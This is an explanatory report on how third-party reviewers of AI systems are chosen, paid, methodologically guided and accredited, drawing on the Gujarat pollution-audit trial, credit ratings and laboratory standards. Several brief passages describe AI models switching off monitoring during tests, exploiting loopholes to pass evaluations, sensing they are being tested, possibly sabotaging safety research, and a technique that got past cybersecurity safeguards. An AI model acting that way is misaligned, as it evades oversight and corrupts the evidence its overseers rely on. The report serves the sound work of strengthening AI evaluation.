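The best evidence on whether such pressure changes what reviewers report comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. The scheme had many of the safeguards that AI rules rely on. Audit teams needed set qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average,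 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things in 2009 and 2010:

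- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

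The colleges also took surprise readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants emitted more soot and dust from their boiler chimneys than the law allowed, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, at 73 per cent of the plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 19 per cent.

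Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement was therefore not simply due to more honest or skilful firms joining the new system.

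Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent over it. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from a truthful report. An honest audit of hiring software may likewise change little if nobody acts on a poor result.

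The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. They also caution that two years is a short period and that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors.

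Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors, and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines and still list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks. Copying only one part of the reform may not produce the same result.

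### Ratings before and after the issuer paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky loans. Critics of developer-paid evaluation cite this precedent most readily, but the crisis alone does not prove that the payments caused the agencies' mistakes. The agencies may also have honestly misjudged the housing market.

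A cleaner comparison comes from 1974, when the rating agency S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to the same level after it. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater.

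But a more generous rating is not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. S&P may have been too strict before. The Gujarat researchers avoided this ambiguity because they had a second reading from the same chimney.

Letting the users of a rating pay for it does not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are biased towards the paying investor's own position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably recognise a biased rating.

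*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the way agencies were paid. In its model, concern for reputation keeps ratings sound whoever pays. Regulation could distort AI reviews in a similar way. If a favourable review brings a legal advantage, such as the protection in lawsuits that an early version of California's SB 813 offered, companies will want the review whether or not anyone believes it.

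### Bias that auditors don't notice

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known what they were doing. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most auditors who slant their conclusions are unaware of it, a process they call "moral seduction". Reviewers of AI may be more prone to this unconscious bias than to deliberate fabrication.

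Being chosen and paid by the client can bias a reviewer through ordinary habits of thought. People who want a certain conclusion notice the evidence for it and are more critical of the evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject what the client has prepared. Each concession also makes the next one easier. An auditor who lets a doubtful accounting practice pass one year may accept a slightly worse one the next, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake.

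The same could happen to an evaluator. Suppose a model switches off its monitoring in 2 per cent of test tasks, and the evaluator accepts the developer's explanation that the test was faulty. If the next model does so in 4 per cent of tasks, the developer can give the same explanation, and rejecting it would cast doubt on the evaluator's previous report.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which a tie to an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. If so, an evaluator's declaration of independence, even if sincere, is weak evidence that the evaluator is independent.

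The evidence from real audits is less clear. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire its auditor lowers audit quality. They cite three studies that found large consulting fees had some biasing effect on auditors, and six on the other side. *A balancing act*, an article from Temple University's Fox School of Business, describes a study in which auditors resigned rather than compromise their independence for an influential client.

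Reputation gives reviewers a reason to be honest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reporting was still common. Fear of lawsuits may also restrain reviewers, but Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant, uncertain penalty can outweigh the immediate loss of a client. They add that a firm's interests differ from those of the partner in charge, whose career may depend on one client. Disclosure has a mixed record. From 2000, American companies had to reveal what they paid their auditors for other services, and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom still followed.

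The title of MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* expresses the most pessimistic view. The Gujarat results are evidence against it, because the same firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. They provide less evidence about unconscious bias, which a reviewer might still develop after months of working with a client, even if somebody else assigned that client.

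### What carries over to AI

The trial's clearest lesson for AI is that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did little in Gujarat while plants could choose a lenient auditor. Most AI rules combine similar safeguards with the same freedom to choose a reviewer.

The back-checks are harder to copy. Any competent laboratory can repeat a pollution reading, and some tests of AI can be repeated too. If an evaluator gave the hiring software 5,000 pairs of applications that differed only in graduation year, a second laboratory could repeat 1,000 of them and compare the results. But nobody can measure whether a developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk is good enough. Two honest experts may disagree, so a bonus for matching the second expert would reward conformity instead of accuracy.

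Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable reviewers. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations for testing the safety of frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people in total. Each organisation has its own speciality, so a lottery could assign experts on biological weapons to examine a model for deception. They would be independent but lack the expertise to do the work. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where this takes a long time, such as the audit of company accounts.

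Frontier AI evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. If a central fund paid an evaluator but the developer could still refuse it access to the next model, the evaluator would have almost as much reason to soften its findings. Its assignment therefore has to include a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence. The main alternatives move the conflict of interest elsewhere.

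| Model | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An administrator | AI companies, through the fund | Reviewers want to please the administrator, and companies want to influence it |
| Levy for a public body | The body, or still the company if the levy pays only for oversight | AI companies, by law | The body depends on the industry's income |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the company | The company | A reviewer may look for faults that justify the regulator's suspicion |
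| Philanthropy or public money | The funder or the reviewer | Donors or taxpayers | Donors' beliefs or politics decide which risks get attention |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, and indirectly its customers | The insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover |

The proposal from Kalkar and colleagues is the closest to the Gujarat reform. The law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance. Reviewers would bid for each job with a plan of the work, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would check the plans for quality before comparing prices. If several reviewers qualified, the work would rotate among them or go to the best bid. A company could object to a reviewer with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Reviewers would be paid at agreed stages and get nothing extra for finding more failures.

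A voluntary version proposed in Tech Policy Press would have each leading developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for their financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it. Companies could set this up without waiting for a law, but they could also stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, illustrates the problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

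Supporters of a levy often point to the body that oversees American auditors. Listed companies and securities dealers must fund it by law, so it doesn't rely on donations. But the levy pays only for the overseer. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the levy is a good model for collecting money but not for choosing reviewers. The fees that drug companies pay towards the American regulator's reviews of new medicines are a closer match, because the regulator also decides whether to approve them.

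Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm always pays. When the authority makes the appointment, the firm can't choose a friendly reviewer. Such reviews suit cases where something already looks wrong, but they can't prevent a problem that a regulator hears about only after an AI system is released. Using them for AI would also require defining how much suspicion justifies the cost.

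Philanthropy already pays for much of the third-party evaluation of frontier models. This lets evaluators avoid relying on developers' money, but Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small for the task. Donors also have opinions about which dangers matter, as critics of the evaluators' ties to effective altruism have complained. Governments can spend more. The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, though a new government could change its priorities. Combining several sources of money and keeping the funders out of decisions can limit their influence. For example, the American government and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees that neither sponsor controls oversee the research and review its results.

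Linking inspection to insurance has the oldest precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and colleagues see them as natural clients for honest reviews. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from the idea.

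This model is weak because insurers pay only for claims, and some harm never leads to a claim. If the hiring software rejects 10,000 older applicants and only three sue, the insurer has a reason to care only about those three. Catastrophes pose the opposite problem, because one AI failure could affect so many customers at once that no insurer could cover the losses. Tech Policy Press argues that insurers will encourage rigorous reviews only if the law makes developers liable for more of the damage.

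For frontier models, a compulsory fund with guaranteed access looks like the best of these options. The developer would neither choose its reviewer nor pay it directly, and the money would not depend on donors' priorities or on which losses an insurer covers. The fund would need an administrator that doesn't exist yet. For ordinary products such as hiring software, a city or state could start with the simpler system Gujarat uses now, which keeps a list of qualified reviewers, assigns them at random and fixes the price.

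### Limits on fees from one client

Until someone other than the client chooses the reviewer, limiting the share of a reviewing firm's income that comes from one client might at least make it easier for the firm to refuse that client's demands. A firm needs at least ten clients to stay within a limit of 10 per cent, and seven to stay within 15 per cent.

Few firms could find that many frontier developers to work for. If a specialist evaluator had two developers as clients, a limit of 15 per cent per client would mean that at least 70 per cent of its income had to come from elsewhere. With five such clients, at least a quarter would still have to come from elsewhere, or half if the limit were 10 per cent.

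A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit on fees, since a $50 million frontier audit is only 0.25 per cent of the income of a firm that earns $20 billion. But the partner who runs the audit and signs the report could still be under pressure, because their whole career may depend on that client. The limit also does not cover access to future models or free credits for using them, which may matter more to a small laboratory than cash.

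Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, without naming one. It might work better to change what happens when an evaluator exceeds the limit. Accountants who get too much of their income from a smaller audit client must consider an outside check on their work, but don't have to drop the client. An evaluator above 15 per cent could likewise keep the client, but publish the figure and have another organisation recheck its main findings. This would keep scarce experts in the field, and the threshold for giving up a client could be lowered as more developers and evaluators enter the market.

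## What methods make a reviewer's conclusion sound?

A reviewer under no pressure from anyone can still be wrong. An honest evaluator that tests the hiring software only on applications from recent graduates will still miss any bias against older people. Reviewers of AI also have few settled methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

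### Define the claim

Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only within a stated boundary, which specifies the version of the system, its permitted uses, the people who operate it, the data and outside tools that affect its results, and anything the reviewer left out. The hiring-software company might claim that changing only the graduation year on an application moves the applicant by more than five places in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The complete claim would be limited to version 4.2 and to retail jobs advertised by British employers. An American hospital could then see that the claim doesn't cover its hiring.

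OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Each needs a different test. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator should give it the tools and budget that a capable attacker would use. To compare two models, the evaluator should test both under the same conditions, even if neither performs at its best. A reader who doesn't know which test produced a score may mistake an ordinary performance for the most the model can do.

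A precise claim can also be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer might submit its safest model for review while its own staff use a riskier one. Or it might protect its public product well but keep the model itself on poorly secured servers, where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. Few reviewers have the time or access for that, but any reviewer can avoid presenting a finding about one model as a finding about its developer.

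### Fix the criteria and the test plan

Besides suitable criteria, a reviewer needs a plan for applying them, written before the results come in. Suppose the hiring software treats everyone equally, and a reviewer makes 20 comparisons between groups of applicants, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Without such a plan, a reviewer who wanted to find a fault could report only the false alarm, and one who wanted to please the company could try different analyses until a real gap disappeared.

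Scientists guard against this with preregistration, which means recording the questions, measures and threshold for success in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* goes further and describes preregistration as approving both the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator sets up the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the joint tests, published the paper in July 2026.

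A reviewer who only follows a plan can also miss problems nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they learn more, and to spend some time trying to break the system. Reviewers can do both if they report which tests they planned and which they added later. If an added test gives a surprising result, reviewers should normally check that result with a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

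### Secure access and protect the test

The type of access a reviewer has to a model limits which claims they can test. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. For example, if the hiring-software company won't show its file of complaints from older applicants, the reviewer shouldn't assume the file is empty.

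Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, which would make later scores worthless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also add distinctive "canary" text to their questions. If a later model reproduces that text, it was probably trained on the test.

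Technology may eventually reduce the need for such promises. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that runs a test inside secure hardware, so that neither side sees the other's confidential material. So far, they have tried it only on small systems that no customers use.

### Gather evidence that bears on the claim

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The third joint test run by the International Network shows how hard this is. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how safely two models handled tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were harmless but ambiguous, such as sending a message when two contacts had the same name. A model failed such a task if it did something harmful, but also if it refused outright or could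 not work the tools, so a low safety score could partly reflect poor tool use.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two statistical checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a mathematics test correlated almost perfectly with their scores on a test of following long instructions, the mathematics test might mainly measure instruction-following.

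Many test designers don't check that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough, because pairs of experts who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The articles date from 2024 or earlier, so newer benchmarks may be better. But outside evaluators often reuse public benchmarks and inherit any weaknesses in them.

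Ecological validity concerns whether test conditions resemble real use. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Some reused questions from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the examiners had picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on these questions does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers. However, realistic tests can be costly or dangerous. Seah and colleagues gave their models simulated tools so that nobody could lose money, and accepted a less realistic test.

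Elicitation means drawing out what a system can do. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the British institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text it processes) improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so even that result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

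An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score may be reporting a lucky result. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the test questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the rest, and use the remainder only for the final score. With 500 questions, that might leave 120 for the final score. If a model got half of them right, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 points if all 500 were used. A less precise score is usually better than an inflated one. Evaluators with very large sets of questions can reserve a bigger share for the final score.

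The reviewer must also check that the tested version is the one customers use. A developer can alter a model's behaviour by changing only its standing instructions, filters or tools. The International Network adds that companies hosting the same model may run it differently, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. To check the hiring software, a reviewer could send 200 of the test applications through an ordinary customer's account and compare the rankings with those from the tested version. If the two sets differed by more than repeated runs of the tested version do, the company would need to explain why.

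### Test the evidence

A careful reviewer looks for other explanations of a result before relying on it. METR, one of the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting loopholes. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Deciding which successes to exclude takes judgement, so OpenAI wants evaluators to report which ones they disqualified and why.

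Faults can also lower scores. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or a model may refuse to attempt it. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts of failures and odd results, since an average score won't show these causes.

Evaluators increasingly use one AI model to grade another. The International Network wants them to compare the grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. Seah and colleagues did this with two grading models, counting how often each disagreed with human annotators about whether a task was passed or failed. But the annotators could consult the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The check is more independent when annotators can't see the automated grades.

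Reviewers can also make factual mistakes that the company would notice at once. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct errors and add evidence at set points, with its responses on record. Readers could then see whether a conclusion softened after the company objected.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose a reviewer tests the company's claim about graduation years with 300 pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year. A pair fails if its two applications end up more than five places apart, and no pair fails.

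If the true failure rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.994 per cent. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of trials, gives almost the same answer. If the software handles 2 million applications a year, up to 20,000 could still fail.

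A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the reviewer could no longer confirm the company's claim. Dismissing one odd result as a glitch could therefore change the reviewer's conclusion.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose the reviewer made the 300 pairs from only 30 CVs, using ten different graduation years for each. If the software treats every version of a CV the same way, the reviewer effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. If it treats the versions only partly alike, the upper bound lies between that figure and the one for 300 independent trials.

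It also assumes that the trials represent actual use. If all 300 pairs are for retail jobs but a fifth of the applications the software handles are for engineering jobs, the reviewer knows nothing about that fifth. In the worst case, the overall failure rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 per cent, and testing another 10,000 retail pairs would hardly lower that figure.

The method is least useful against attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. A model could refuse 300 typical requests for help with a cyberattack and still comply with a cleverly worded one. In a test of GPT-5.5, experts at the British institute found a single technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators of safeguards therefore need to search for failures rather than sample typical requests, and to report how hard they searched.

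### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. They also give cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and main evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
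| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; prompts to several versions of a model, company statements, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents or safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective use of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
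| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on computer hardware, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

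AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, and the dates for reaching them depended on large investments starting soon. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the reviewed company to pay the auditors.

Accountants' two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, reflect how far the practitioner has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion about a fixed subject. An AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examines and how far the auditor trusts what the company says. The two scales therefore don't line up, even though both use the name "limited assurance". A practitioner could give reasonable assurance on one table of selection rates with far less access than AAL-3 requires, but an auditor would need AAL-3 access to rule out most secret training runs.

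AAL-1's wording resembles that of accountants' limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which the auditor "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They concede that engagements as short as AAL-1's would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields.

Unlike the accountants' labels, the new scale shows what kind of dishonesty an audit could miss. But the boundaries between its levels are much vaguer, and Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary. METR's near-employee access at Anthropic resembles the access needed for the middle levels. But access alone isn't enough for even AAL-2, because auditors at that level must draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves.

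### Two guides for evaluators

The International Network's document and OpenAI's playbook came out within two months of each other, and both are for third-party evaluators. Although they cover different work, both recommend that evaluators state the purpose of a test, record the model's exact settings, and check for cheating, broken tasks and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

The International Network's guide covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do, and assumes that the evaluator uses an existing test. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies and the interpretation of results. OpenAI concentrates on systems that use tools over many steps and on attacks against safeguards, and doesn't try to settle how to test for harmful tendencies. Neither offers much help to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model would deceive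 its developer.

The International Network is stricter about statistics and asks for margins of error, repeated trials, enough questions to detect a difference, and separate data for adjusting prompts. OpenAI's list of what reports should contain omits margins of error but asks for more detail on resources, including the number of attempts, the computing cost and, where possible, the expected cost per success. A low cost per attempt can make a low success rate important. If an ability works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $2, an attacker can expect one success for about $100.

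They also differ on software. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work with it. The International Network names two testing tools, the British institute's Inspect and a Singaporean foundation's Moonshot. Both recommendations are reasonable, but each publisher is partly recommending its own products. OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its demand for strong elicitation would tend to make them look more dangerous, so it doesn't seem to be an attempt to weaken scrutiny.

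The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that they are running the model badly. This check is useful, but an evaluator who kept changing the settings until the scores matched would only confirm what the developer had already reported.

UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

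### What laboratories have that AI evaluators lack

Laboratories that test water or blood separate the question of whether a method works from the question of whether a particular laboratory can carry it out. AI evaluators often treat these as one question.

ISO/IEC 17025, the main standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that invents or modifies a method to validate it by showing that it suits its purpose. A laboratory using a standard method need only verify that it can perform the method properly, according to European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods*. Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, will not accredit a laboratory for an in-house method until the laboratory has finished validating it. OLAS's *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019) lists ways to validate a method, including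 measuring a sample with a known value, varying the conditions, and comparing results with another method or laboratory.

The graduation-year test could go through the same process. A laboratory could build one ranking program that penalises older applicants by a known amount and another that ignores age. A valid test should detect the penalty in the first program and find none in the second. The laboratory could then change the layout of the CVs to see whether the results stay the same, and ask a second laboratory to repeat the test. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the first laboratory would have to assess any later change to the method, and validate the method again if the change affected the original validation.

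Proficiency testing addresses the second question. Under ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023), an organiser gives the same item to several laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. The organiser must plan how to prevent laboratories from colluding. A common score is the difference between the laboratory's result and the assigned value, divided by a standard deviation set for the exercise. If the biased program fails 12 per cent of pairs, a laboratory reports 19 per cent, and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the score is (19 − 12) / 2 = 3.5. Organisers usually treat a score of 3 or more as a sign that something went wrong.

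A draft policy that UKAS (2026) put out for consultation would require a laboratory to take part in relevant schemes where they exist, and to perform well or correct the cause of a poor result before accreditation. If no scheme exists, the laboratory would have to show by other means that its tests remain valid. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding simulated cases, unannounced, to evaluators' ordinary work, since people may take more care when they know someone is checking.

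AI evaluation has no such system. Kalkar and colleagues find that there are not yet standards or institutions for establishing that evaluators are competent and their methods are valid. ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, but guidance on checking AI systems does not prove that a particular test works.

The International Network's joint exercises are the nearest equivalent to comparisons between laboratories, but their purpose was to improve methods. In the third exercise, held in July 2025, Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and information leaks itself, so the results couldn't show whether nine institutes working separately would have reached the same answer. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after that one.

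The right answer would be harder to establish in a proficiency scheme for AI than in one for water laboratories. An organiser can add a known amount of lead to water, but nobody knows how often a frontier model would deceive its developer. ISO/IEC allow organisers to use a consensus of laboratories' results instead, but laboratories that share a blind spot will agree on the wrong value. A good start would be a small downloadable model in which the organiser had hidden a fault, so that every laboratory tested the same model and the organiser knew the right answer. Finding the planted fault wouldn't prove that a laboratory could find natural ones, but missing it would suggest a weakness in the laboratory's methods.

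### Report what the evidence supports

A sound review can still mislead people if the report leaves out the review's limits. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the review's scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. A reader should be able to tell whether the auditor left out a risk because it didn't apply, because time ran out, or because the company refused access. Kalkar and colleagues also want reports to include conflicting results and untested conditions, and want reviewers to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

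The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) follows much of this advice. Testers examined whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research and found "initial evidence against" this risk in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. They also said they had used a limited set of scenarios, that the model's possible awareness of the test complicated the result, and that they hadn't examined other routes to harm. The finding therefore doesn't support a claim that the British government found the model safe.

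Some details should remain private. The Canadian institute, whose advice the British post summarises, favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, a company could publish a summary of the audit if the auditor attested that the summary was fair.

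Sometimes the right conclusion is that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose an employer will buy the hiring software only if its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, so the reviewer can't yet tell whether the software meets the requirement. About 3,000 independent, representative trials without a failure would be enough to conclude that it does. An honest reviewer would report that 300 trials were too few to decide, rather than that they "found no problems".

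Accountants who can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion can issue a disclaimer of conclusion. AI evaluators need this option more, because their methods are newer and their access is often incomplete. But clients seldom want to pay for "we don't know", and a reviewer who hopes for more work may be tempted to give a more definite answer. A contract could reduce that temptation by listing "insufficient evidence" as a possible finding, with the same fee and right to publish as any other.

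## Who checks the reviewers?

Independence rules and careful test plans achieve little if nobody notices when a reviewer ignores them. The auditors who invented pollution readings in Gujarat were certified. Three kinds of outsider can hold reviewers to the rules. An accreditation body examines a reviewing organisation and its procedures, a professional body sets standards for individuals and disciplines them, and a public overseer inspects finished reviews. Only accreditation is already used on any real scale in AI, and it mostly covers bodies that certify AI management systems.

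### How accreditation works

India's accreditation board, NABCB, normally lets a certifier apply for accreditation after it has operated for six months and granted at least two certificates (*Accreditation Procedure for Management Systems Certification Bodies*, 2026). The certifier's first clients therefore get unaccredited certificates, which it may later replace with accredited ones if it shows that the audits met NABCB's criteria.

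NABCB starts by reviewing the certifier's documents. The certifier fills in NABCB's checklist to show which of its own procedures meets each clause of the two ISO/IEC standards, and the assessors mark each answer yes or no. If the documents still fall short after three rounds, NABCB may reject the application.

Assessors then visit the certifier's office, where they have unrestricted access to records of clients, complaints and certification decisions. If they suspect fraud, they may also examine and copy financial records.

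Finally, NABCB's assessors watch the certifier's auditors at work, normally at both stages of one client's initial audit. If the client sold software for ranking job applicants, the assessors could see whether the auditors asked for test results or simply believed the manager. But the certifier must send NABCB the audit plan and the auditors' qualifications a week beforehand, so it knows which audit the assessors will watch and can prepare.

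A committee makes the accreditation decision. Its members must not have taken part in the assessment or had any relationship with the certifier in the past two years that could influence them. The first accreditation lasts three years and each renewal four. Assessors return within the first year and then annually. Between visits, NABCB collects information on new certificates every quarter and may ask for audit reports at random. It can also make surprise visits, usually after a complaint or suspected fraud.

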